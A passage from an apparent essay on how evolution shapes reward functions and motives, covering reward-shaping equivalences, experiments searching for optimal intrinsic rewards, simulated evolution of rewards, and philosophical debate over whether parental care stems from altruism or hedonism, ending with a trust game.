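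Shaping and scaling don't account for all the reward functions that lead to the same behaviour. When an action can have several outcomes, only its average reward affects the best policy, so reward can move from one outcome to another as long as the average stays the same. Imagine two animals that dig for roots and succeed half the time. The first gets 2 points for finding a root and none for failing, while the second gets 1 point each time it digs. Their best policy is the same, though we'd say that the first likes roots and the second likes digging. If roots become scarcer and only a quarter of attempts succeed, digging is worth an average of half a point to the first animal but still a whole point to the second.

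Skalse and colleagues point out that rewards for changes that can't happen in a given environment can take any value. This is why concern and distress are equivalent in a world without pills or easy escapes. In the example of the cot, shaping and scaling leave us three numbers to choose freely: the potential of the fire, the potential of the rug and the overall scale. The parent can't get from the fire to the cot in one step, so the reward for doing that is a fourth free number. Each further impossible change adds another.

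Even rewards for things that can happen can vary somewhat without changing behaviour, if the agent has something better to do. Suppose the parent with the original reward also got 1.8 points for carrying the child from the rug back to the fire. Going back and then completing the rescue would be worth 1.8 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.9 points, and going straight to the cot is worth 10, so the parent would always go straight to the cot, just as it would without the extra reward. Now suppose the family moves to a larger house, where the parent has to cross a hall to reach the cot. From the rug, the rescue is now worth 9 points, while going back and forth between the rug and the fire forever is worth about 9.5, so the parent with the extra reward never gets to the cot.

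Skalse and colleagues also consider agents that sometimes choose worse actions, but do so less often the more they stand to lose. In one common model, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βA), where A is the action's value minus that of the best action, and β is the agent's sensitivity to this difference. With two actions whose values differ by 1 and β = 1, the agent chooses the worse action 27% of the time. Doubling all its rewards reduces this to 12%. Scaling therefore changes such an agent's behaviour, even though it doesn't change the best policy. Shaping doesn't change its behaviour, because it shifts the value of every action in a given state by the same amount.

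### The speed of learning

An animal has to learn much of its behaviour, and it may die before it reaches its best policy. Two reward functions with the same best policy can therefore lead to different behaviour for most of an animal's life, and so to different fitness.

The family with the cot shows how. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate of how much each action is worth in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took part of the way towards the reward it just got plus γ times its best estimate for the next state. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and move halfway each time. On the first rescue, the parent with the original reward gets no points for leaving the fire, and its estimates for the rug are still 0, so its estimate for leaving the fire stays at 0. Its estimate for carrying the child from the rug to the cot rises to 5. Its estimate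 for leaving the fire doesn't rise until the second rescue, when it becomes half of 0.9 × 5, or 2.25. With shaping, that estimate is 2.25 after the first step of the first rescue. This head start could save a child if a parent faces only a few such emergencies in a lifetime.

The parent would get the same head start if it kept the original reward but began with better estimates. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial estimates include the potential. In our example, this second learner would be born estimating that being on the rug is worth 5 points. Leaving the fire would then raise its estimate for that action to half of 0.9 × 5, again 2.25. For many ways of choosing actions, the two learners behave identically throughout their lives. So even if selection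 strongly favours fast learning, it may not determine whether an animal enjoys a useful step or is born expecting it to lead to something good.

### Searching for the best reward function

If fitness is what counts, one might expect the best reward function to be fitness itself. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested this by separating the two. They took a learning agent, gave it a reward function, and let it live in an environment drawn at random from some set. They then counted its fitness over its whole life and averaged this over many environments. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average:

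r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is the history of a life lived with reward function r, F(h) is its fitness, and E is the average over environments and chance events. The agent itself learns only from r and never sees F.

In their Hungry–Thirsty experiment, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water, and these locations vary from one life to the next. The agent gains a unit of fitness for each step on which it isn't hungry, and eating keeps hunger away for only one step. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After drinking, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning points to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Each agent lived for 75,000 steps.

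Many of these reward functions did better than the best one based on fitness alone, which by definition ignores thirst. The best of all gave 1.0 or 0.5 points for not being hungry, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.05 for being both. It therefore penalised thirst itself. Agents could have learned the value of water from its effect on eating, but they learned it sooner with the direct penalty. Fitness peaked when thirst lowered a hungry agent's reward by an extra 0.04 points per step, and agents with much larger penalties drank so often that they hardly ate.

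The experiment also included two kinds of fitness-based reward that, in theory, have the same best policy. One kind gave points for not being hungry and exactly zero otherwise, while the other subtracted a little on every hungry step. Even the best reward of the first kind did very poorly. The researchers think this is probably because small penalties make agents explore, since any action an agent has tried looks worse than those it hasn't.

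Wiewiora's result lets us quantify this for their second experiment, Boxes. In one version, the best fitness-based reward gave 0.5 points after a meal and −0.01 on every other step, with γ = 0.99. Subtracting 0.01 from every reward is the same as shaping with a potential of 1 everywhere, which is the same as starting the agent with the expectation that every action leads to 1 point. A meal is worth 0.51 points more than an ordinary step, so the agent in effect starts out expecting about two meals from any action.

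The Boxes experiment places two boxes in corners of the same grid. A closed box always contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats within one step of opening the box. Open boxes close again at random. The researchers compared 54,000 reward functions. In one version, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so nothing an agent did in the first half of its life could raise its fitness at the time. The best reward function still made opening a box less unpleasant than doing other things while hungry. Its agents played with the empty boxes early in life, so they already knew how to get food when it appeared. They ran back and forth between the two boxes, whereas agents with a fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one. Some other reward functions kept both boxes open more of the time, but their agents didn't stop to eat enough.

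Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* why shaping couldn't have done this. As Wiewiora's result implies, the effect of shaping fades as the agent learns, so a fondness for boxes produced by shaping would have faded during the hungry years, before it became useful. They added a third experiment, in which a bird looks for a worm at the ends of three corridors. The bird can see the worm only when they are in the same place, and after each meal a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird replans its route at every step, using a map of the world that it learns from experience but that doesn't record where it has just looked.

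| Reward function | Average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Best found: mostly novelty, and a little for eating | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating worms kept expecting them where it had found them before, and got stuck. The best reward function gave nearly seven times as much weight to doing things the bird hadn't done recently as to eating. This bird calculates the best plan for its map instead of building up estimates slowly, so small penalties for hunger made no difference, and all the fitness-based rewards led to exactly the same behaviour.

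In these experiments, rewarding something other than fitness makes up for a limitation of the agent, such as a short life or a poor memory. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, reached a similar conclusion about people. An agent that fully understood how the world works would do best to want as many descendants as possible, but any other agent benefits from valuing intermediate things such as food and sex.

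Some evidence suggests that animals value some of these intermediate things for their own sake. Hungry rats sometimes explore a new place instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to do so. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. Exploring also stays rewarding even when it leads to nothing else, whereas a learned reward normally wears off. These findings count against an older theory that animals learn to like exploring because it has led to food in the past. Curiosity looks more like an ultimate desire than an instrumental one, in the terms used for the three parents.

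None of this establishes that evolution would find the same reward function every time. Singh and colleagues tried every candidate on a fixed list in the first two experiments, and they don't report repeated searches that ended with different rewards of similar fitness. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to evolution by using genetic programming, which breeds short computer programs through mutation and selection, to find reward functions for the Hungry–Thirsty world. With the same information about hunger and thirst, the search found a reward function that beat the best on the earlier list, because it could choose values between those listed. It did slightly better still when the reward could depend on the agent's position. Adding up to four variables that contained only random numbers slowed the search relatively little. Niekum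 doesn't report whether repeated searches reached different rewards of similar fitness either.

In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) found that an evolved reward gave agents only a slight advantage when the world stayed the same, and a larger one when it changed or when agents had short lives. This would make sense if much of the advantage comes from learning sooner, since an agent without the evolved reward has time to catch up if it lives long in a stable world.

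### Simulated births and deaths

In the searches so far, a researcher defined fitness and picked the winners. In two more recent simulations, selection happens through births and deaths. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, built a small ecosystem in which creatures called Ents eat plants, mate, starve and eat one another. An Ent gets rewards for eating, reproducing and collecting various items, including useless coins. Each mother passes on a reward function that depends on her own experience. If she has earned more reward from coins than her inherited expectation for her age, her young get a larger reward for coins, and if she has earned less, they get a smaller one. This is closer to cultural inheritance than to genetic inheritance, although a mother that starves passes on nothing.

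Bailey then made coins more and more plentiful. Ents that were too busy collecting them didn't eat or mate enough. All 80 populations with fixed rewards died out, including those that could go on learning and those whose bodies could evolve. When mothers could adjust the rewards but bodies could not evolve, 18 of 22 populations survived. When bodies could evolve too, 9 of 12 populations survived a slower increase in coins, but all 12 that faced a faster increase died out. The reward for a coin started at 0.3 and fell to between 0.02 and 0.06 in the survivors. When coins instead provided energy and made reproduction more likely, their reward rose to the maximum of 1 in all 12 runs and the reward for ordinary food fell sharply, making the taste for once-useless coins the Ents' main motive for getting energy.

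The reward for coins was mostly consistent across Bailey's repeated runs. The reward for food varied more, ending up anywhere from 0.22 to 0.42 in the populations that survived useless coins without evolving new bodies. These differences aren't just a matter of scale, because Bailey fixed the penalty for pain at −1. However, Bailey reports only whether populations survived and how large they were, and doesn't compare the fitness of Ents with different rewards for food. We therefore can't tell whether rewards within this range were equally fit or selection hadn't yet narrowed the range.

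*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) gives the clearest case of different runs reaching different rewards. Its agents are discs that push themselves around a flat arena and eat food they bump into. Eating adds energy and moving uses it up. Agents with more energy are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. Children inherit two numbers from their parent, the reward for eating and the reward for the force of their own movements, with random mutations. They inherit no skills, so every agent has to learn to find food from scratch. Both rewards started close to zero, and the simulation ran for 300 to 400 generations.

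Kanagawa and Doya expected eating to become pleasant and movement unpleasant, since movement costs energy. In all five runs of the basic version, the reward for eating became almost always positive, usually strongly so. The reward for movement became slightly negative in three runs but strongly positive in the other two. The researchers suggest that enjoying movement helps a newborn agent, which hasn't yet learned where food comes from, to find its first meals by chance. It is probably a handicap later, because the agent keeps wasting energy after it has learned to forage.

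The evolved rewards also depended on the environment. When the food kept moving from one corner of the arena to another, the reward for movement was mostly negative in all five runs. When food was so plentiful that it was hard to miss, the reward for eating became only slightly positive and the reward for movement evolved in no consistent direction. Rewards for less important foods also varied widely. In most runs, agents even evolved a positive reward for eating a poisonous food that reduced their energy, though it was smaller than the reward for normal food. Drift may explain some of this, since these populations had at most 200 members.

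An agent that enjoys movement and an agent that dislikes it aren't equivalent in the sense of Ng and colleagues, because no shaping or scaling turns one reward into the other. Once they have learned to find food, they should behave differently. They could still be equally fit, if enjoying movement gives an agent a good enough start to make up for the energy it wastes. Alternatively, the populations that enjoy movement may have had unlucky mutations early on and be stuck with a worse reward function. Kanagawa and Doya didn't compare the fitness of the two kinds, which could be done by putting equal numbers of both into the same arena and counting their descendants.

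## Reliability, availability and cost of rival motives for parental care

Sober and Wilson proposed a method for predicting which of several possible mechanisms evolved, and used it to argue that human parents want their children to do well for the children's own sake. The method compares mechanisms on availability, reliability and energetic efficiency. Availability matters because selection can spread only variants that have arisen. Reliability is how consistently a mechanism produces a behaviour when an animal needs it, and energetic efficiency is how little energy the body uses to build and run the mechanism. In the fitness formula, reliability affects the payoff to behaviour, B, and energetic efficiency affects the cost, C.

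### Two ways to avoid oxygen

They illustrated reliability with a bacterium that has to avoid oxygen. It could detect oxygen and swim away from it, or it could detect depth and swim down, because deeper water usually contains less oxygen.

Suppose that depth is a correct guide to oxygen 90% of the time, and that either kind of detector reads correctly 95% of the time. A bacterium with an oxygen detector is then right 95% of the time. A bacterium with a depth detector is right when depth is a good guide and the detector works (0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%), or when two errors happen to cancel out (0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%), which makes 86%. More generally, if a detector reads correctly with probability a, and depth is a correct guide with probability c, the depth detector is right about oxygen with probability

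ca + (1 − c)(1 − a) = a − (1 − c)(2a − 1)

This is less than a whenever depth is an imperfect guide and the detector is better than a coin toss.

Sober and Wilson call this the Direct/Indirect Asymmetry Principle, which states that detecting what matters is more reliable than detecting something correlated with it. The principle holds if the two detectors are equally accurate at detecting their own targets and the depth detector responds to oxygen only through depth. If the oxygen detector were right only 80% of the time, the bacterium would do better to rely on depth.

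Their Two-is-Better-than-One Principle holds that two detectors are more reliable than one if they are at least partly independent. A bacterium that swims down when either detector goes off fails to detect oxygen only when both fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.7% of the time instead of 5%. However, it also flees from harmless water about 18% of the time instead of 5%. If harmful and harmless water are equally common, adding the depth detector is worthwhile only if failing to detect oxygen is more than about three times as harmful as a false alarm. The energy the detector uses raises that threshold further.

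Real magnetotactic bacteria resemble this one. They contain tiny magnetic structures that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field, which slopes downwards in the Northern Hemisphere and upwards in the Southern. *Flagella and Swimming Behavior of Marine Magnetotactic Bacteria* reports that northern ones mostly swim north and southern ones south, which would take both down to water with less oxygen. But oxygen levels in marine sediment keep shifting, so the bacteria have to respond to oxygen as well. According to *Directional matching of swimming polarity provides a competitive advantage during bacterial magneto-aerotaxis*, oxygen sensing plays the dominant role, and the magnetic field probably helps by reducing a three-dimensional search to a search along a line. *Magnetotactic advantage in stable sediment by long-term observations of magnetotactic bacteria* describes one type in which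 the oxygen level determines which way the cell swims along the field. The two senses in such a cell do different jobs, so neither is simply a back-up for the other.

### Three kinds of parent

Sober and Wilson applied the same reasoning to three kinds of parent. A hedonistic parent does whatever they believe will bring them the most pleasure and least pain, and helps the child because its troubles pain them. An altruistic parent does whatever they believe is best for the child. A pluralistic parent has both motives. The hedonist is much like the distressed parent at the fire, and the altruist is much like the concerned one.

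Sober and Wilson thought that altruism was as likely to have been available as hedonism, because both need only beliefs and desires. They also thought that both would use about the same energy. As Garson (2016) puts it in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, there is no reason to think that representing someone else eating ice cream takes more effort than representing oneself eating it. That leaves reliability as the possible difference between them. Distress is like depth here, since it tends to go with danger to the child but isn't what matters for the parent's fitness.

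Suppose that when a child is in danger, a hedonistic parent comes to believe it 95% of the time, that this belief causes distress 90% of the time, and that the distressed parent always acts. The table compares this parent with the others.

| Parent | Calculation | Chance of acting |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonist | 0.95 × 0.9 | 85.5% |
| Altruist who always acts on the belief | 0.95 | 95% |
| Altruist who fails to act on the belief 10% of the time | 0.95 × 0.9 | 85.5% |
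| Pluralist with two independent routes, each failing 10% of the time | 0.95 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) | 94% |

The altruist's advantage in the second row depends entirely on the assumption that nothing can go wrong between belief and action, which some work on emotion gives reason to doubt. *Pleasure and Desire* (2025) distinguishes a desire's urge to act from its valence, which is how good or bad something feels, and holds that valence, rather than the urge, enters directly into decisions. If so, an altruist would also need to feel bad about the child's danger before deciding to help, and this step could fail as often as the hedonist's does.

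The third row could describe a real altruist rather than a hedonist, even though the parent needs such a feeling. Carruthers argues in *Human Motives* that displeasure represents its object as bad. On this view, a parent who feels bad about the fire is responding to the fire and may have no aim concerning the feeling.

But the hedonist may have an extra step. If distress leads to helping only 90% of the time, the hedonist acts in 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 77% of cases, and the altruist in the third row again acts more often. The result depends on how many steps each motive involves and how often each step fails, and Sober and Wilson had no measurements of either.

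The effect on fitness also depends on how often a single failure is fatal. If one child in 1,000 meets a danger that only an immediate response from its parent can avert, the 9.5-point gap between the first two rows changes a child's chance of survival by 0.0095%. This is about twice the threshold below which chance outweighs selection in a population with an effective size of 10,000. If one child in 20 met such a danger, the difference would be almost 0.5%, and selection would be very effective.

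Much of parental care allows second chances, though. A hungry baby that gets no response will cry again. If failures on different occasions are independent, the hedonist responds to at least one of three cries 99.7% of the time and the altruist 99.99%, so most of the difference disappears. A parent who no longer wants to help at all endangers a baby much more than one who occasionally misses a cry.

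### Can distress do the job?

In *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Stich identifies four arguments in Sober and Wilson's case and finds only the last one powerful.

The first argument, shown in the table, is that a hedonist's distress won't be perfectly correlated with the belief that the child is doing badly. Stich agrees, but points out that fear, anger and disgust also depend on links between beliefs and feelings. Evolution could in principle have given us an ultimate desire to protect ourselves when we believe we are in danger, without any fear. It gave us fear, so Sober and Wilson need a further reason to expect parental care to be different.

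This shows that mechanisms involving feelings can evolve and work well, but not that natural selection would favor them over a direct desire for the child's welfare if both were available. Fear is also an imperfect comparison, because a frightened person may run without first working out that running will end the fear, whereas the hedonistic parent helps only as a means to feeling better.

The first argument has a more serious problem. The link between belief and distress is inside the parent, so mutations could strengthen it, whereas no mutation in a bacterium can make depth a better guide to oxygen. If one child in 1,000 meets a decisive danger, selection could effectively favour such mutations until the link failed only about 5% of the time. By then, switching from hedonism to an altruism that never failed would also raise fitness by only about 0.005%, which is right at the threshold for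 effective selection. So if suitable mutations arose and had only small drawbacks, selection might improve a hedonistic mechanism until replacing it would bring almost no advantage.

Sober and Wilson's second argument is that the distress also has to be strong enough. Seeing one's child do well must be more pleasant than eating chocolate ice cream or having a massage, or a hedonist would choose those instead. They thought this might take "tricky engineering". Stich replies that fear involves the same difficulty, since the sight of a tiger on the path has to frighten us much more than the thought of stubbing a toe while running away. He also credits the philosopher Edouard Machery with the point that altruists have other ultimate desires too, so evolution has to make their concern for the child stronger than those. An altruist who cares more about ice cream than about the child is no better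 a parent than a hedonist with weak distress, so the second argument gives altruism no advantage.

Both arguments assume that the hedonist is already in distress when deciding to help. Stich calls this current-pain hedonism and describes a simpler alternative, future-pain hedonism, in which the parent isn't distressed yet but expects to feel bad later if they don't help. The belief that the child is in danger doesn't have to cause this parent distress at the time, so neither argument applies. Sober and Wilson thought their case applied equally to a hedonist who acts to avoid future pain. They are right in one respect, because a parent whose predicted bad feelings never come has evidence that the prediction was wrong.

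### Is a second motive worth its cost?

The third argument applies the Two-is-Better-than-One Principle. A pluralist can act out of either concern or distress if the other fails to arise. Sober and Wilson compare this to the back-up systems that engineers put in spacecraft. Stich answers that engineers also leave crucial systems without back-ups, as the loss of the space shuttle Columbia showed, and that humans evolved only one heart and one liver. Back-ups nearly always have some disadvantage, and Sober and Wilson give no reason to think that the benefit of this one would outweigh it.

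In the table, a second motive raises a parent's chance of acting from 85.5% to about 94%, or by 8.55 percentage points. By a rough calculation, if one child in 1,000 meets a decisive danger, selection favours the second motive only if it lowers fitness by less than about 0.0086%. If one child in 20 does, the limit rises to about 0.43%. A parent who already has beliefs and desires may need very little extra energy for one more desire, so the second motive could well be worth having, but this is a guess about the energy needed.

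A second motive also helps less if it tends to fail when the first does. Suppose that half the failures of each motive are due to exhaustion, which disables both at once. The pluralist then acts 90% of the time, so about half the benefit of the second motive is lost. And because both motives depend on the belief that the child is in danger, neither helps when the parent hasn't noticed the danger. A cry that distressed the parent without any belief about danger would be a better back-up.

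Even if two motives are better than one, the second doesn't have to be altruistic. A parent who wants both to end their own present distress and to avoid later punishment has two motives to help, and may be as reliable as the pluralist if the two fail independently. So the third argument supports having several motives more strongly than it supports having an altruistic one.

### What if helping stops feeling good?

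Sober and Wilson's fourth argument is about learning. A hedonist wants to help only because they believe helping will make them feel better. If they help and don't feel better, they should become less inclined to help next time. An altruist wouldn't lose interest in their child for this reason.

Stich notes that one disappointment needn't have this effect. The hedonist might conclude that they had chosen the wrong way to help, and still believe that the right way would make them feel better. But a belief about what makes one feel better can change, like any other belief. A parent could lose it because of good evidence, misleading evidence or a strange theory about the mind, and would then stop caring for the child except by accident. If a hedonist had a 1% chance of losing the belief each year, about 14% would lose it before their child turned 15. This would be far worse for the child than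 a parent who occasionally failed to feel distress. Stich considers the argument original and powerful.

He thinks it fails anyway, because the hedonist may not need an ordinary belief. The mind also contains what he calls sub-doxastic states, which are like beliefs except that other beliefs can't easily change them. In the linguist Noam Chomsky's theory, for example, people follow rules of grammar that they can't observe in themselves, and someone with a completely mistaken theory of those rules goes on speaking as before. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke propose that children are born with core beliefs about objects, and that these beliefs still affect people's reasoning even after they learn a physical theory that contradicts them.

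Suppose a parent has a state of this kind, which represents that not helping their child will feel bad. Neither disappointment nor theory could remove it, so the parent would always want to help. Stich concludes that a hedonist with such a state would be as reliable as an altruist, so selection couldn't favour altruism for being more reliable. He doesn't claim that parents are hedonists.

A parent whose state represents only that helping will relieve their present distress might still take a pill that ended the distress, or walk away. A state that represents that not helping will always feel bad is more effective. A parent with this state would turn down the pill, because the state would still guide their choices as if the pill couldn't work. This hedonist would then act like the altruist even in the test meant to tell them apart. The two would differ only in stranger circumstances. For example,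 if they stopped minding pain or wanting pleasure, the hedonist would lose the desire to help and the altruist would keep it.

It is also debatable whether the desire to help is still instrumental in this case, because the parent may not believe that helping leads to anything else they want, and may even sincerely deny it. Stich says it is natural to call the desire instrumental, since it depends on the desire to avoid pain. If instrumental desires were defined as requiring a proper belief, the parent would count as an altruist, but only because of that definition.

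Garson replies on Sober and Wilson's behalf that the sub-doxastic state narrows the gap in reliability but doesn't close it. A hedonist needs a desire for their own pleasure, a sub-doxastic state and a resulting desire for the child's welfare, while an altruist needs only a desire for the child's welfare. The hedonist therefore has more parts that can go wrong, and a mutation might, for instance, stop the sub-doxastic state from developing. Garson adds that very small differences in fitness can have major effects over a long time.

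Some differences, however, are too small for selection to act on effectively. Suppose one person in 100,000 is born with a new mutation that stops the state from developing, and that none of their children survive. This lowers the average fitness of hedonists by 0.001%, a fifth of the threshold for an effective population size of 10,000. An altruistic variant with an advantage of that size would be only about 1.2 times as likely as a neutral one to spread to everyone. For the difference to reach the threshold, the hedonist would need about five parts this vulnerable. Garson's reply would be stronger in a species with a much larger effective population.

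The philosopher Armin Schulz defended Sober and Wilson's argument in 2011. Garson cites this defence to support a more modest use of the argument, as one piece of evidence alongside findings from neuroscience and social psychology. This is reasonable, but it means the evolutionary argument can't settle the question by itself. The last of the four arguments is the strongest against hedonism, but it applies only to hedonists who can change their minds about what will make them feel better.

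### Desires that depend on rewards

*Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations* (Brunero 2002) describes another rival to altruism. Sober and Wilson had argued that psychological experiments can't refute egoism, because an egoist can always suggest some internal reward that the experimenters didn't rule out, such as avoiding guilt or getting a warm feeling. Brunero raises the same objection to their evolutionary argument. He imagines a parent who follows the altruist's rule of doing whatever they believe is best for the child, but only because following it brings internal rewards. This parent and the altruist behave identically, so selection can't favour one over the other.

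Sober and Wilson could answer that the two would behave differently in some situations. Brunero argues that psychologists could then look for the difference in an experiment, and the evolutionary argument would no longer be needed. But selection can act on a difference of 0.01% in how often parents save their children, which an experiment with a few hundred people couldn't detect. It would act slowly, though. An altruistic variant with that advantage would take more than 90,000 generations to go from 1% of the population to 99%, or about 2.3 million years in humans.

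Brunero also questions whether the parent who gets internal rewards is an egoist. Alice wants her father to be healthy because she believes this will make her mother happy, so she treats his health as a means to something else. Barry also wants his father to be healthy, and having this desire gives him a warm feeling, but he has no belief about the connection. Since he doesn't treat his father's health as a means to the feeling, we can't infer from the feeling what he ultimately wants. Sober and Wilson compared people who help for internal rewards to a heroin addict who helps others only because that is how he gets heroin. But the addict knows how he gets his heroin and is guided by this knowledge, so he resembles Alice.

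Garson similarly distinguishes inferential hedonism from reinforcement hedonism. Inferential hedonism is the view Sober and Wilson attacked, that people ultimately want only pleasure and the avoidance of pain. Under reinforcement hedonism, people can ultimately want anything, including other people's welfare, but an ultimate desire lasts only if satisfying it, or imagining satisfying it, is pleasant. A reinforcement hedonist can therefore be a psychological altruist.

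Garson finds some support for this in the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson's experiments with rats. A rat drinks sugar water, and the experimenter makes it feel sick several hours later. The rat later seeks out sugar water again, apparently unaware that the water will now make it ill. It feels sick as soon as it tastes the water, and quickly stops wanting it. Dickinson thinks the sickness changes how much the rat values sugar water, even though the rat's goal was the water and not a feeling. Garson accepts that inferential hedonism could also explain the results.

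He argues that Sober and Wilson's case can't easily be used against reinforcement hedonism. Their altruist and hedonist differed only in what they wanted, so it was plausible that they used the same amount of energy. We can't assume the same of a mind that maintains desires through pleasure and one that maintains them in some other way, because they have different machinery. Reliability is still a problem. A parent worn out by months of crying may get little pleasure from looking after the baby, and a desire for its welfare that depended on pleasure could fade, though imagining the child happy and grown up might sustain it. Whether evolution would have done better to protect the desire from such changes in pleasure depends on the resources that protection would require.

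Schulz returned to the subject with Gualtiero Piccinini. Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, distinguish two kinds of altruistic motive by where they come from. In both, the individual wants another's welfare for its own sake. What they call classical altruism comes mainly from an innate disposition to want to help certain others when they are in need, while nonclassical altruism comes mainly from learning through reward. They argue that different mechanisms do best in different conditions:

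| Mechanism | Conditions in which it does well | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic response, such as a reflex | The same response works every time | Cooperation in most social insects |
| Self-interested calculation | The helper can predict what they will get in return | Exchanging favours |
| Classical altruism | Helping reliably pays, but the best way to help varies | Care for needy offspring |
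| Nonclassical altruism | Whether helping pays varies between generations but is stable within a lifetime | Soldiers' care for their comrades |

Piccinini and Schulz regard automatic responses as the default explanation of helping, because these evolved before desires and are easier for evolution to produce. Human parents need something more flexible, since a child may need food, warmth, medicine or rescue from a fire. Wolves, vervet monkeys and vampire bats live in groups where some members take help without returning it. An innate desire to help everyone in the group would be too easy to exploit, so these animals benefit from learning whom to help.

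Their main objection to egoism is that the calculations are often too hard. Someone who helps a stranger usually can't know whether the stranger will return the favour or whether helping will benefit them in some other way. This is a good reason to doubt that all helping comes from self-interested calculation. It is a weaker objection for parental care, because a hedonistic parent only has to notice that the baby's crying is unpleasant and that feeding the baby stops it, without predicting anyone's gratitude.

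The distinction between the two kinds of altruism also reveals a gap in Sober and Wilson's comparison. An innate desire for a child's welfare and a learned one can be equally altruistic in content but may differ in how reliably they arise. As Piccinini and Schulz acknowledge, some earlier motive must start the learned desire, and a newborn can't wait long for its parents to learn. An innate desire has the advantage when nearly every generation needs it, as in the care of human infants.

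### How many motives are left

Sober and Wilson's argument gives good reason to doubt that parents care for their children only because of an ordinary, revisable belief that doing so will make them feel better. It also makes it more likely that parents have several motives. But a hedonistic parent with a sub-doxastic state that is hard enough to revise, a parent with a lasting desire for the child's welfare, and a parent with both could be so close in fitness that chance would largely determine which type prevailed.

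The comparison also leaves out other possible motives, such as ultimately wanting to do one's duty, to obey God or to be admired. Some such motives could depend more on culture than on genes. Stich later argued in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism* that even if psychological altruism exists in some or all human groups, it may have no purely evolutionary explanation.

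Altruistic motives vary too. One parent might ultimately want the child to survive, another might want it to be happy, and a third might want the best for any child they have raised from birth, whether or not it is their own. As long as happy children usually survived and most parents raised their own children, these desires would have led to much the same care. Few parents seem to have the desire most directly tied to fitness, which is to leave as many descendants as possible, even though the Direct/Indirect Asymmetry Principle might seem to favour desires closer to fitness. Samuelson and Swinkels argued that this desire would be best only for an agent that fully understood how the world works. Variants with this desire may also never have arisen.

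## When other individuals can perceive motives

Sober and Wilson compared parents by how reliably they protect their children and how much energy their motives use. They did not consider how other people treat someone whose motive they have noticed, which is the last part of the fitness formula. Suppose neighbours can tell a concerned parent from a distressed one, and prefer to leave their children with the concerned one, who is less likely to walk away. The concerned parent then gets more favours in return and may raise more children, even if both parents treat their own children the same way.

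### Emotions as commitments

The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a kidnapper who loses his nerve and would free his victim if he could be sure she wouldn't go to the police. She would gladly promise not to, but both know that once she is free she will have no reason to keep the promise. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells Schelling's solution, in which the victim confesses to a terrible crime of her own so that each can send the other to prison, though few victims have such a crime to confess.

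The economist Frank (1987) argued in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that a conscience can solve problems of this kind. A blush may give away a lie, but being known as someone who blushes is a great advantage when other people decide whether to trust you. In one of Frank's examples, two friends consider opening a restaurant. The cook could overstate the cost of the food, and the bookkeeper could falsify the accounts. If each would feel too guilty to cheat, and each knows this about the other, they can go ahead. Two people who would feel no guilt about cheating would have to give up the idea, although both would have profited from it.

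Anger can work in the same way, as Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, a review of Frank's later book. Taking revenge often does the avenger more harm than good, so a calculating person would let a cheat get away with it. But people are more careful with someone who is known to take revenge even when it harms them. If the threat works, the revenge never happens. Selection normally acts only on what ancestors did in the situations they met, but here a reaction to a situation that never arises affects fitness, because other people expect it.

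### A trust game

Suppose one player, the truster, decides whether to trust another, the partner. Without trust, each gets 1 unit of fitness. If the partner honours the trust, each gets 2. If the partner betrays it, the partner gets 3 and the truster gets 0. A truster who expects betrayal will withhold trust, so both get 1.

Now let some partners feel too guilty to betray anyone. If trusters trust everybody, betrayers get 3 and honest partners get 2, so betrayers spread. But if trusters recognise and refuse betrayers with probability q, a betrayer's average is

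q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3 = 3 − 2q

Betrayers average less than the honest partner's 2 only when q is greater than one half. They average 2.2 when q = 0.4 and 1.8 when q = 0.6.

This assumes that trusters never mistake an honest partner for a betrayer. If they do so with probability e, honest partners receive an average payoff of 2 − e, and q must be greater than (1 + e)/2. Trusters who judge both types equally well must be right more than two-thirds of the time.

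Even good judges don't always have reason to use their judgement. Suppose they are right 80% of the time. If more than 80% of partners are honest, someone who looks dishonest is still more likely to be honest than not, so people do best to trust everybody, and betrayers become more common. If fewer than 20% are honest, someone who looks honest is probably a betrayer, and nobody trusts anyone. Between these limits, honesty spreads. A population that starts with 30% honest partners will rise to about 80% and stay there, whereas one that starts with 10% never develops any trust.

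*The Evolution of Trust(worthiness) in the Net* (Güth and Kliemt, 2004) describes the same pattern in a model where checking a partner may cost something. Unless checking is free and perfect, trustworthiness lasts only if enough people are trustworthy to begin with, and some untrustworthy people always remain. Güth and Kliemt think the founders of eBay were lucky to start with enough honest traders.

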